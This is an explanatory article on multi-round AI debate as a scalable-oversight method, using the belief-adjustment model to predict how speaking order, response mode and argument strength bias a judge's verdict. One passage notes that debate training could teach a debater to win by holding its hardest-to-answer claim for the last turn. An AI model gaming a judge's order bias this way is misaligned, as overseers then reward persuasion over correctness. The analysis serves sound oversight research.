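# Speaking order in multi-round AI debates: what the belief-adjustment model predicts

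## What is a multi-round AI debate, and why might speaking order matter?

In an AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, picks one of the answers. Researchers study debate as a form of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors. The idea is that a judge who could not work out the answer alone may still recognise which debater has the better case, provided that each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. In a multi-round debate, each side speaks several times. One side goes first, and if the sides strictly alternate, the other has the last word.

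### The original proposal

In the procedure proposed in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge reads the exchange and names a winner. The payoff is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss. The judge could simply be told to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. Both debaters may defend the same answer, though later experiments mostly assign them opposing ones. Debate in this sense is a training method in which the verdict is the reward. The same AI model can play both sides, and after training it can answer questions without debating.

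The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which Irving and colleagues leave open to experiment. In their example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's preference can flip with each statement, and the debate should continue until neither debater can flip it again. With a fixed limit on statements, it may end before then. Alice would probably win this debate if it stopped after three statements, and Bob if it stopped after four. Irving and colleagues count such swings at the end of a debate as a failure of the method, and they suggest asking for the judge's opinion between statements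 to see whether it settles.

Later experiments give the method qualified support. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had people debate questions about short stories that the judge had not read. Judges chose the right answer 84 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent when they heard from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that reading a debate between AI systems raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, while weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings. The same paper describes recent work that uses debate to train models. In such training, any systematic bias in the verdicts also biases the rewards.

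### Sequential and simultaneous turns

Suppose a town has one grant to spend on flood protection. Debater A argues for a sea wall, and debater B argues for buying out the lowest-lying houses. They debate for three rounds, and in each round A speaks once, then B speaks once.

A opens with the benefits of the wall, knowing only which side B will take. B reads this before making the case for buy-outs, so it can add that the wall would need raising in thirty years. In the second round, A defends the wall and objects that many owners have refused to sell, and B replies that they refused an older, lower offer. A uses its last turn to argue that the higher offer would exhaust the grant. B then closes by saying that the national government will match any money spent on buy-outs. Even if A knows that this scheme ended last year, it has no turn left to tell the judge.

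*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) calls this format sequential. The debater who goes second in a round also sees the first debater's argument from that round. In a simultaneous debate, both debaters see only the earlier rounds when they write their arguments. The table below numbers the six turns in the order the judge reads them.

| Turn | Debater | Sequential: has read | Sequential: opponent can reply in | Simultaneous: has read | Simultaneous: opponent can reply in |
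|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing | 2, 4, 6 | nothing | 4, 6 |
| 2 | B | 1 | 3, 5 | nothing | 3, 5 |
| 3 | A | 1–2 | 4, 6 | 1–2 | 6 |
| 4 | B | 1–3 | 5 | 1–2 | 5 |
| 5 | A | 1–4 | 6 | 1–4 | no turn |
| 6 | B | 1–5 | no turn | 1–4 | no turn |

A, the opening debater, has read the same amount before each turn in both formats. B, the closing debater, has read one extra turn each time it writes in a sequential debate, so it can answer all three of A's turns, while A can answer only two of B's. In a simultaneous debate, each can answer two of the other's turns, and both final turns go unanswered. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, describe both the second debater's extra chance to attack and its irrefutable final word as unjustified advantages.

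Even when debaters write their arguments simultaneously, the judge reads one before the other. In the transcripts of Kenton and colleagues, the debater called Alice always appears above the one called Bob. Experimenters can correct for this by presenting a simultaneous debate a second time with the arguments swapped. They cannot do this with a sequential debate, because B would then be answering an argument that the judge had not yet read.

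Actual experiments vary this pattern. Michael and colleagues have both debaters write opening statements simultaneously and then alternate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) use six alternating turns about a detective story. Two turns set out facts, two accuse a suspect and two are rebuttals. Their rules forbid new evidence in the rebuttals, which would have stopped B from producing the matching grant at the last moment.

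Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that going first could be a significant advantage or a significant disadvantage. Their small experiment points to a disadvantage. Two programs saw a handwritten digit and disputed which digit it was. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time, three each, to a judge program that saw nothing else. When the dishonest program had to name its false digit in advance, the honest one won 87.4 percent of games when it moved first and 90.4 percent when it moved second. When the dishonest program did not have to name a digit in advance, the figures were 67.4 and 81.5 percent. The second player gained from choosing its pixels after seeing the opponent's. The order in which the judge took in the evidence cannot explain the difference, because it received all six pixels as a single picture with no record of their order.

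"Debate" can also mean a cooperative procedure in which several AI agents speak in turn and the majority decides the answer. In that setting, *When Order Matters* (2026) reports the opposite tendency, with a strong agent influencing the result more when it speaks first than when it speaks last. Because those agents pool their answers, the finding is weak evidence of how a separate judge would decide between two opponents.

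### Primacy, recency and response mode

People read a debate piece by piece, and psychologists have found that the order alone can change what they conclude. A primacy effect occurs when earlier evidence weighs more in the final judgment than the same evidence would if it came later. With a primacy effect, someone who hears that a new colleague is generous and then that she is often late ends up with a warmer opinion of her than if the order were reversed. A recency effect is the opposite. A hotel guest whose one bad night was the last of five may rate the stay lower than a guest whose one bad night was the first.

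Detecting primacy or recency requires comparing two orders of the same items. Let J(+, −) be the final judgment of a claim after a favourable item followed by an unfavourable one, and J(−, +) the judgment after the same two items in reverse order. Primacy means that J(+, −) is greater than J(−, +), and recency means that it is smaller. In a debate, primacy would help the opening debater and recency the closing one. The closing debater can also win because its last turn contains a good reply, but that is an effect of content and would not require a biased judge.

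Response mode is the way someone collects a judgment. A teacher who pencils in a provisional mark and revises it after every page of an essay is judging step by step. A colleague who reads to the end and then writes down one mark is judging in the end-of-sequence mode. This difference may decide whether order matters. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado gave people the evidence in a criminal case and found a recency effect among those who judged it item by item, but no order effect among those who judged it in whole sets. They also note that courts differ on who speaks last. A defendant in the UK may address the court last before the verdict, while in the US the prosecution closes with a rebuttal.

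Experiments on AI debate use both response modes. In Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge enters a probability for each answer in every round, and the debaters can see these probabilities. Liu and colleagues' 369 participants had to open the turns one at a time but gave a single verdict at the end. An early suggestion was to ask judges for their opinion between statements to check whether a debate is converging. Doing so would change the response mode, which might alter the result being checked.

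### Questions without an answer key

Speaking order can distort a verdict on any subject, but the distortion is easier to detect when someone knows the right answer. Suppose judges would pick the correct side 70 percent of the time if order had no effect, and speaking last raises either side's chance of winning by ten percentage points. Accuracy is then 80 percent when the correct debater speaks last and 60 percent when the correct debater speaks first. An experimenter with an answer key can split the results this way and see the gap. But if the correct debater speaks last half the time, overall accuracy is still 70 percent. So Kenton and colleagues' finding of no significant difference in judge accuracy between sequential and simultaneous debates does not by itself rule out an order effect that cancels in the average.

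In the flood grant debate, someone can check whether the matching scheme still exists, but no one can look up whether the town ought to build the wall. That depends on how much risk the residents will accept, what they owe to people who don't want to move, and guesses about the next fifty years. If the judge chooses buy-outs because B spoke last, the verdict looks the same as one B earned with better arguments, and no one can later expose the error by checking it against a correct answer. Speaking order probably also has more influence on questions of value and strategy. A verified quotation that contradicts one side can end a dispute about a story wherever it appears in the debate, whereas a judge who has to balance considerations that don't cancel out relies more on an overall impression.

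Carro and colleagues used questions of this sort in their 2025 experiments, including moral dilemmas and contested matters of opinion. The questions had no correct answers, so they could not measure the judge's accuracy, but they could count how often each speaking position won. If neither position has an advantage and the sides are well balanced, the second debater should win about half the time. In their sequential debates, an AI judge favoured the second debater significantly more often than that. An order effect on a question of judgment can therefore be detectable across a few hundred debates but not in any one of them, which is a problem for anyone who wants to act on a single verdict.

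Training could make matters worse, because a debater that wins more often by saving its hardest claim to answer for the final turn will learn to do so. That claim may even be true. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that honest debaters who lead the judge to a correct verdict may still choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order to disclose them.

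Speaking order may favor the opening debater or the closing debater, depending on the conditions. Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992) can help predict which. It treats a person's current belief as an anchor that new evidence adjusts up or down, and its predictions depend on the response mode, the number of items of evidence and their complexity. The model is a good place to start because the designer of a debate controls most of these factors.

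However, applying the belief-adjustment model to AI debate is an extrapolation. *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005), a review of the model's use in accounting research, describes it as a framework for studying how individuals make decisions. A debate with a human judge is closer to that setting, but it still differs from Qiao and Lagnado's experiment. Their participants read four fixed pieces of evidence for one side and then four for the other, whereas debaters alternate and can write each turn in answer to the one before. Applying the model to an AI judge is a larger extrapolation. A language model may receive the whole transcript at once, and it is an open question whether anything inside it works like a belief that changes with each argument. The model's predictions might hold for human judges and fail for AI ones, or AI judges might show the same order effects for different reasons.

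## How does the belief-adjustment model turn a sequence of arguments into a judgment?

In the belief-adjustment model, each argument adjusts the current belief, and the result becomes the anchor for the next argument. Order affects the final judgment because the size of each adjustment depends on the current belief.

### The step-by-step rule

For a judge who revises after every item of evidence, the rule is

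Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − R]

where

- Sₖ is the belief in the claim after k items, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and S₀ is the belief before any evidence;
- Sₖ₋₁ is the belief just before item k, which serves as the anchor;
- xₖ is the kth item, and s(xₖ) is the judge's own rating of it;
- R is the reference point with which the judge compares that rating;
- wₖ is the adjustment weight, from 0 to 1, which sets how much of the difference between the rating and the reference point passes into the belief.

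In the flood grant debate, the claim is that the town should build the sea wall, so A's arguments are favourable evidence and B's are unfavourable. If the judge starts with a belief of 0.5, rates A's opening argument at 0.6 against a reference point of 0, and gives it a weight of 0.5, the new belief is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The judge's belief is therefore already 0.8 when B makes its first argument.

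The rating s(xₖ) is subjective, so two judges who both follow the rule can read the same argument and change their beliefs by different amounts. This makes the model flexible, but an experimenter who wants to predict a judge's final belief has to find out how the judge rates each argument separately.

### Evaluation and estimation

Hogarth and Einhorn distinguish two ways in which a judge can encode evidence, and they correspond to different reference points.

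In evaluation, the judge decides whether an item counts for or against the claim and rates it from −1 to +1. The reference point R is 0, so even a weak item raises the belief if its rating is positive, and any item with a negative rating lowers it.

In estimation, the judge places each item on the same 0-to-1 scale as the belief and compares it with the current belief, so R = Sₖ₋₁. Substituting this into the rule gives

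Sₖ = (1 − wₖ)Sₖ₋₁ + wₖs(xₖ)

which is a running average of the old belief and the new item.

Suppose the judge's belief in the wall is 0.8 and A adds that the top of the wall would make a pleasant promenade. A judge who evaluates will count this as a small point in favour and raise the belief slightly. A judge who estimates may feel that this argument, taken alone, supports the wall only at 0.6. If the argument has a weight of 0.25, the belief falls from 0.8 to 0.75. A has therefore lost ground by making a true and relevant point for its own side.

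A debate judge who has to pick between two answers is probably closer to evaluation, because the judge would naturally ask which side each argument helps. A judge who scores how convincing a debater's overall case is may shift towards estimation.

In a debate, a reference point of 0 may also lead the model to overestimate the effect of weak arguments. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, asked people to judge whether five sticks were longer than five inches on average. Two contestants each showed one stick, and participants knew that one contestant wanted the answer "longer" and the other wanted "shorter". A six-inch stick is slight evidence for "longer". But 67 percent of participants expected a contestant to show the stick that best supported their side, and among them weak evidence lowered the average belief in the contestant's preferred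 answer to 34.7, on a scale where 50 is neutral. They seem to have reasoned that a contestant with a longer stick would have shown it. The other participants stayed at about 50.

Barnett and colleagues fitted several models to these first judgments. The simplest version of Hogarth and Einhorn's rule, with R = 0, did much worse than a version in which evidence counted in favour only if it reached a minimum strength. A model of listeners who reason about the speaker's motives did slightly better than both, but by less than the uncertainty in the scores. The judge in an AI debate also knows that each debater is trying to win, and might take a weak closing argument as a sign that B has nothing better. The standard model with R = 0 would still count that argument slightly in B's favour, so it could overstate the benefit of speaking last when B has little left to say.

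### The contrast assumption

Nothing so far makes order matter in evaluation. If wₖ were constant, the judge would simply add up the arguments for and subtract the arguments against, and the total would be the same in any order, at least while the belief stayed clear of 0 and 1. Hogarth and Einhorn's contrast assumption makes the weight depend on the current belief:

wₖ = αSₖ₋₁ for unfavourable evidence

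wₖ = β(1 − Sₖ₋₁) for favourable evidence

The parameters α and β range from 0 to 1 and measure the judge's sensitivity to evidence against and for the claim, respectively. Someone who distrusts sea walls might have a high α and a low β. *INFORMATION SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) describes a contrast or surprise effect, in which a strongly held belief falls more after negative information and rises less after positive information.

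Write p for the strength of a favourable item and n for the strength of an unfavourable one, both as positive numbers. In evaluation the rule then becomes

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + βp(1 − Sₖ₋₁) for a favourable item

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ − αnSₖ₋₁ for an unfavourable item

A favourable argument closes a fixed fraction, βp, of the distance between the current belief and certainty. An unfavourable argument removes a fixed fraction, αn, of whatever belief there is. With both fractions at 0.3, the same two arguments have these effects at different starting points:

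| Current belief in the wall | Change after A's argument | Change after B's argument |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.27 | −0.03 |
| 0.5 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| 0.9 | +0.03 | −0.27 |

When the judge's belief in A's position is at 0.9, A can raise it by at most 0.1, while B can lower it by as much as 0.9. A debater's argument therefore changes the judge's belief most when the opponent has just been persuasive.

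### Two opposing arguments in both orders

Take one argument for the wall and one against it, and let a = αn and b = βp. If the favourable argument comes first, the belief rises to S₀ + b(1 − S₀), and the unfavourable argument then multiplies this by 1 − a:

J(+, −) = (1 − a)[S₀ + b(1 − S₀)] = (1 − a)(1 − b)S₀ + b − ab

If the unfavourable argument comes first, the belief falls to (1 − a)S₀, and the favourable one then closes a fraction b of the remaining distance to 1:

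J(−, +) = (1 − a)S₀ + b[1 − (1 − a)S₀] = (1 − a)(1 − b)S₀ + b

Subtracting the first result from the second leaves

J(−, +) − J(+, −) = ab = αβpn

The judge's belief in the claim ends higher by αβpn when the favourable argument comes last, which is a recency effect. Its size depends only on the judge's two sensitivities and the strengths of the two arguments, not on the starting belief. If either sensitivity, α or β, is 0, the effect vanishes, so a judge in this model could be free of recency merely by ignoring one debater.

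With βp = αn = 0.3, a judge who starts at 0.5 goes to 0.65 and then 0.455 if A speaks first, or to 0.35 and then 0.545 if B speaks first. The next table adds two other starting points.

| Starting belief in the wall | A then B | B then A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.308 | 0.398 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.455 | 0.545 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.651 | 0.741 | 0.09 |

The difference is the same in each row, but it changes the winner only in the middle row. If the judge chooses the wall whenever the final belief is above 0.5, reversing these two arguments changes the verdict only for starting beliefs between about 0.41 and 0.59. An order effect on beliefs can therefore be large enough to detect in the judge's stated probabilities and still leave most verdicts unchanged, especially on questions where judges start with firm views.

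The wording of the claim can matter more than the speaking order. Suppose a judge is more sensitive to evidence against a claim than for it, with α = 0.4 and β = 0.2. A argues for the wall first, then B argues for buy-outs, and both arguments have a strength of 1. If the judge starts at 0.5 and tracks belief in the wall, that belief ends at 0.36. If the judge tracks belief in buy-outs instead, A's argument counts against the claim and B's counts for it. Belief in buy-outs then ends at 0.44, which leaves 0.56 for the wall. Changing the wording therefore shifts the result by 0.20 and changes the winner. Reversing the speaking order shifts the result by only 0.08 under either wording, because the product αβpn stays the same. If α equalled β, the wording would make no difference.

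When all the arguments favour the same side, the rule predicts no order effect. If two favourable items close fractions b₁ and b₂ of the remaining distance to 1, the distance left is (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)(1 − S₀), which is the same in either order. Fractions of 0.3 and 0.1 take a judge from 0.5 to 0.685 whichever comes first. Researchers drew this prediction from versions of the model that circulated before 1992. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990), which applied the model to auditors, makes the prediction for evidence that is all positive or all negative. A debate contains evidence for both sides, so the prediction applies mainly to the order of one debater's points within a single turn.

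The two-argument result applies only to a one-round debate. With more rounds, each earlier pair of arguments also affects the final belief, and the closing debater's gain depends on how much later turns reduce that effect.

### The Bayesian benchmark

Bayesian updating provides a standard for how far order ought to matter. It is easiest to state in odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each item of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the item would be if the claim were true than if it were false. A Bayesian judge multiplies the odds by each likelihood ratio in turn:

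odds after two items = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂

The product of fixed likelihood ratios is the same in any order. *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* notes that the Bayesian approach does not predict an effect of presentation order, although many experiments have found one.

Suppose A's argument moves a Bayesian judge from 0.5 to 0.65, as it did the belief-adjusting judge. The argument's likelihood ratio is then 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. An equally strong argument from B divides the odds by 1.86 and returns the Bayesian judge to 0.5. In the belief-adjustment model, A's argument adds 0.15, but B's subtracts 30 percent of 0.65, or 0.195, so the judge ends at 0.455, below the starting point.

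The two judges differ most when they are already confident. B's argument lowers the Bayesian judge's belief from 0.95 to about 0.91, because one contrary argument cannot undo the evidence behind odds of 19 to 1, but it lowers the belief-adjusting judge's belief from 0.95 to 0.665. An argument of a given strength changes the Bayesian judge's belief most when that judge is undecided, whereas an opposing argument lowers the belief-adjusting judge's belief most when that judge is nearly certain. An overwhelming early case therefore gives a debater little protection with the belief-adjusting judge.

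Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996), in *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, compared people's judgments with the Bayesian answer in a simulated naval task. Forty students used two clues to decide whether an approaching plane was friendly or hostile. The clues were whether the plane was on a commercial route and whether it answered a radio warning by identifying itself as commercial. One positive clue alone implied an 80 percent chance that the plane was friendly, and one negative clue alone implied a 20 percent chance. Two positive clues raised the chance to 94 percent. Conflicting clues cancelled exactly, so the correct answer was 50 percent whichever came first.

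Each student made 50 training decisions and learned after each one whether it was right. Half always saw the route first, and half always heard the radio reply first. Then all of them rated a plane that was off the commercial routes but had identified itself as commercial, giving a new rating after each clue. They rated it friendlier when the reassuring radio reply came last. In training, too, students who always heard the radio reply last were more likely to call this kind of plane friendly than students who heard it first. For planes with the opposite conflict, on a commercial route but silent, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant.

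The students showed a recency effect even though they had learned most of the relevant frequencies from experience and so had some knowledge of what each clue was worth. They also trusted the radio reply less than its record justified. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because a hostile plane could send a false reply. The students gave two items with the same objective value different subjective ratings, as the model allows.

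The condition that likelihood ratios are fixed is hard to meet in debates. B's claim about matching funds matters more after A has argued that buy-outs would exhaust the grant. If A had a chance to dispute the claim and said nothing, its silence is evidence too. A Bayesian judge may take both into account, and will then reach different beliefs when the speaking order changes. A difference in the judge's beliefs between two orders shows a departure from Bayesian reasoning only when the arguments are the same and the order itself carries no information.

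Other models can also explain order effects. In *A Quantum Theoretical Explanation for Probability Judgment Errors*, Busemeyer, Pothos and colleagues use quantum probability, a formalism in which considering two pieces of information in a different order can give a different result. Observing recency is therefore not enough to confirm belief adjustment's contrast assumption. A test has to measure how the size of the effect changes with the evidence.

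### The 1993 test with consistent and inconsistent evidence

Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993) ran such a test in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*. In some of their experiments different people judged different orders, and in others the same people judged several. They found recency when the items conflicted, and it was larger when the conflicting items differed more in subjective value, as they had predicted from the model. It also persisted after training meant to help participants understand the task and assess the evidence better.

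The first two findings agree with the formula αβpn, since making either argument stronger increases both the distance between them and the product of their strengths. But pairs of arguments that are the same distance apart can have different products. Two arguments of strengths 0.5 and 0.5 lie 1.0 apart on the evaluation scale, as do two of strengths 0.9 and 0.1. With α = β = 1, the formula gives an order effect of 0.25 for the equal pair and 0.09 for the unequal one. If the model is right about evaluation, the closing debater's advantage should be greatest when the arguments are strong and evenly matched, and should shrink when one side's argument is weak.

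When the same people judged several orders, the size of the recency effect depended mainly on the difference in value between two items, whether the items conflicted or pointed the same way. The model did not predict this, because under evaluation two items on the same side should produce no order effect.

A running average would produce this pattern. Take two items with ratings u and v on the estimation scale, and a constant weight w. After u and then v, the belief is

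(1 − w)²S₀ + w(1 − w)u + wv

Reversing the items swaps u and v, and the two final beliefs differ by w²(v − u). For a given w, the effect depends only on the distance between the items, so it appears even if both are favourable. With w = 0.3 and items rated 0.9 and 0.6, the judge's final belief is 0.027 higher when the stronger item comes last. With items rated 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.072 higher. Recency that grows with distance suggests that some participants were averaging in a task meant to call for evaluation, but doesn't prove this, since other rules could produce the same pattern.

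The judge's encoding makes little difference to the two debaters, because opposing arguments produce recency either way. It matters more for how a debater arranges its own points. The order of points within a turn should not matter if the judge evaluates, but if the judge averages, B should end its last turn on its best point and leave out the weak ones.

### When the judge responds only at the end

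Hogarth and Einhorn use a different rule for a judge who takes in all the evidence and then makes one adjustment:

Sₖ = S₀ + wₖ[s(x₁, …, xₖ) − R]

Here s(x₁, …, xₖ) is a single rating of the whole body of evidence, such as a weighted average of the items' individual ratings. If the judge begins with a definite belief S₀ and weighs the items without regard to position, their order does not affect the judgment.

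Order affects the judgment when the judge has no initial belief to adjust. The first item can become the anchor, and the judge combines only the remaining items, x₂ to xₖ, into the adjustment. Someone who has never thought about flood protection might form a first impression from A's opening argument and then treat the later arguments as reasons to revise it.

Suppose an opening argument from A puts such a judge at 0.8, and one from B puts the judge at 0.2. The second argument then adjusts the belief using the same fraction as before, 0.3. If A opens, the final belief in the wall is 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.56. If B opens, it is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.44. The final belief in the wall is higher when its advocate speaks first, which is primacy.

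The reversal depends on how far the first argument moves the judge. If A's opening had brought the judge only to 0.65, and B's only to 0.35, the judge would have ended at 0.455 when A went first and 0.545 when B did, the same recency as in the step-by-step calculation. With a fraction of 0.3, primacy appears in this example only if the opening argument sets an anchor beyond about 0.71 for its own side. Going first therefore helps a debater only if its argument moves the judge more as a first impression than it would as an adjustment to a belief the judge already held.

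Response mode also doesn't fully determine how the judge processes the arguments. A judge asked for only one verdict at the end may still privately revise an opinion along the way. Hogarth and Einhorn assume that people tend to do this when the evidence is complex, because combining everything at the end would be too hard. The step-by-step rule then applies even though the judge states only one belief.

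### The prediction grid

Hogarth and Einhorn combine these rules into a grid with three task variables: response mode, series length and the complexity of each item. They count 2 to 12 items as a short series and 17 or more as long, leaving 13 to 16 unclassified. For mixed evidence, where some items favour the claim and others oppose it, the predictions apply to a debate as follows.

| Series | Response mode | Simple items | Complex items |
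|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Step-by-step | Recency: favours the closing debater | Recency: favours the closing debater |
| Short | End-of-sequence | Primacy: favours the opening debater | Recency: favours the closing debater |
| Long | Step-by-step | Force toward primacy: shifts the advantage towards the opening debater | Force toward primacy: shifts the advantage towards the opening debater |
| Long | End-of-sequence | Force toward primacy: shifts the advantage towards the opening debater | Force toward primacy: shifts the advantage towards the opening debater |

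A "force toward primacy" is weaker than a prediction of primacy. Hogarth and Einhorn expect people to become less sensitive to new evidence over a long series, so α and β fall as the items accumulate. This decline counteracts the recency effect from the contrast assumption, but the grid does not specify which effect will be stronger. The closing debater might keep a smaller advantage, or the opening debater might gain the advantage instead.

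For consistent evidence, where every item points the same way, the grid is different in the short series:

| Series | Response mode | Simple items | Complex items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Step-by-step | No order effect | No order effect |
| Short | End-of-sequence | Primacy | No order effect |
| Long | Step-by-step | Force toward primacy | Force toward primacy |
| Long | End-of-sequence | Force toward primacy | Force toward primacy |

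The predictions in the "no order effect" cells follow from the multiplication of fractions shown earlier, assuming the judge is evaluating. The 1993 experiments cast doubt on these predictions.

If each turn counts as one item, the six-turn flood grant debate is a short series of mixed evidence. Its arguments are probably complex, because they depend on costs, property law and forecasts. The grid then predicts an advantage for B, the closing debater, in both response modes. It would predict an advantage for A only if the arguments were simple and the judge gave a single verdict at the end. But the classification is uncertain, because a turn can contain several arguments. Six turns with three arguments each would make 18 items, enough for a long series.

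This flexibility is convenient, but it is also a weakness. In the experiment on risky decisions reported in *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience*, for example, participants doing a balloon-inflation task might have been evaluating or estimating. They responded at every step, but they might have updated their judgment each time, judged whole runs of experience together, or switched between the two. Each combination can lead to a different prediction, so an experimenter who chooses among them after seeing the result can make the model fit almost anything. To test the model fairly on debates, researchers have to decide beforehand what counts as an item, how complex the items are and how the judge will respond.

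The accounting literature gives another reason for caution about individual cells. *Belief Revision in Accounting* found mixed results across studies that used the model, and it criticises most of them for examining variables in isolation. The grid's most distinctive prediction is that a single final verdict reverses the advantage when the arguments are short and simple but not when they are complex. An experiment can test this interaction only if it varies both response mode and complexity.

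## Which debater gains when the judge updates after every turn, and does a single final verdict change that?

In a one-round debate, the step-by-step rule gives the closing debater a gain of αβpn. In a longer debate, the closing debater answers last in every round, but each new round reduces its gain from the round before. The same rule gives the net effect and how often it would change the winner.

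### Adding rounds

As before, each of A's turns for the wall moves the judge's belief a fraction b of the remaining distance to certainty, and each of B's turns reduces the current belief by a fraction a. We call these fractions the pull of each side's turns and assume for now that they stay constant during the debate.

From the one-round calculation, a round changes a belief S to qS + b − ab if A opens and to qS + b if B opens, where q = (1 − a)(1 − b). Both orders keep the fraction q of the earlier belief, and the results differ by ab. Every round produces this difference again, while the differences from earlier rounds shrink by a factor of q. After T rounds, reversing the speaking order therefore changes the final belief by

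ab(1 + q + … + qᵀ⁻¹) = ab(1 − qᵀ)/(1 − q)

With a = b = 0.3, q is 0.49. The change is 0.09 after one round, 0.134 after two and 0.156 after three, and it never exceeds about 0.176. The closing debater's advantage grows with each round, but the first two rounds produce most of it.

The influence of the starting belief fades at the same rate. After three rounds, only q³, or about 12 percent, of any initial difference between two judges' beliefs remains, so a judge who began at 0.9 and one who began at 0.1 finish less than 0.1 apart.

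### From beliefs to verdicts

The table shows the starting beliefs for which speaking order decides the winner between evenly matched debaters, using the same threshold of 0.5 for choosing the wall.

| Pull of every turn | Rounds | Change in final belief when the order is reversed | Starting beliefs for which order decides the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.134 | 0.22 to 0.78 |
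| 0.3 | 3 | 0.156 | all |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.018 | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.025 | 0.48 to 0.52 |

With a pull of 0.3, even a judge who begins certain that the town should build the wall ends a three-round debate at 0.481 if A opens, and chooses buy-outs. The effect of speaking order on belief has less than doubled since the first round, but the range of starting beliefs for which order decides the verdict has grown from a fifth of the scale to all of it. Most of that growth occurs because the starting belief loses its influence. Without that influence, two evenly matched debaters leave the judge close to 0.5, where the last turn is enough to decide the verdict.

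If both debaters have the same pull x, the closing debater wins whatever the judge believed at the start, provided the debate runs for enough rounds T that (1 − x)²ᵀ is less than x/2. This takes three rounds when x is 0.3, six when x is 0.2, and fifteen when x is 0.1.

An opening debater with better arguments can still win. If the judge starts at 0.5, A, who opens, wins when a is greater than b/(1 − b), regardless of the number of rounds. When B's turns have a pull of 0.3, A's need more than 0.43, a severe handicap. When B's have a pull of 0.1, A's need only a little over 0.11. The rule always favours the closing debater when the sides are equal, but the judge's sensitivity determines whether that advantage decides most debates or only near ties.

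The result for a constant pull of 0.3 is hard to believe. It implies that a resident who has wanted a sea wall for twenty years would stop supporting it after three evenly matched exchanges if B spoke last. No judge could finish with more than 0.7 confidence in A either, because B's last turn always removes 30 percent of the judge's current belief in A. Hogarth and Einhorn partly avoid this problem by letting sensitivity decline over a long series. For a six-turn debate, the best check is the size of the order effect people show when they update after each item.

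### Experiments that change the response mode

Qiao and Lagnado based their criminal case loosely on that of Sally Clark, a British mother whose murder conviction was overturned on appeal in 2003. Their 159 participants read either the four prosecution items or the four defence items first. The 81 people in the step-by-step group gave a probability of guilt and a verdict after every item, while the 78 in the end-of-sequence group gave them after each set of four.

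The step-by-step group ended with an average probability of guilt of 0.67 when the prosecution's evidence came last and 0.48 when the defence's came last. Their verdicts changed in the same direction. In the end-of-sequence group, order had no significant effect on probability ratings or verdicts. The interaction between order, stage and response mode was significant, which is better evidence that response mode matters than the difference in significance between the two groups.

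However, the end-of-sequence group gave two verdicts, one halfway through and one at the end. Under the belief-adjustment model, the halfway judgment should have made recency more likely, because each set could have acted as one large item, with the second adjusting the belief that the first had produced. The group showed no recency, which is hard for the model to explain, but this result doesn't show what would have happened with only one judgment.

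The step-by-step result gives a rough estimate of pull. Four items in a row with pull x have a combined pull of 1 − (1 − x)⁴, and if all eight items are equally strong, the order effect is the square of that combined pull. An effect of 0.19 then implies a pull of about 0.13 per item. If the same items had alternated between prosecution and defence, the formula for four rounds gives an order effect of only about 0.05. The effect is larger when each side presents its whole case at once because the later side then argues against a belief that four consecutive items have raised, whereas neither side moves the belief that far when they alternate. A trial with two blocks of evidence is therefore likely to show more recency than a debate with the same evidence.

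With a pull of 0.13, order would decide an evenly matched three-round debate if the judge's starting belief were between about 0.45 and 0.55. A would need a pull of a little over 0.15 to open and still win before an undecided judge. This prediction is more believable than a guaranteed win for B, although a turn in a debate may contain several pieces of evidence and so have a greater pull than a single item in the experiment.

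Qiao and Lagnado then ran a mixed version, in which participants judged the first set item by item and the second set as a whole. Among the 93 people they analysed, the average probability of guilt was 0.61 with the prosecution last and 0.55 with the defence last, which was not a significant difference. They conclude that recency depends on judging the latest evidence step by step. But the difference was in the direction of recency, and a study of this size could easily miss a small effect. No group judged the first set as a whole and the second item by item, so it is hard to tell whether recency requires step-by-step judgments only at the end or throughout.

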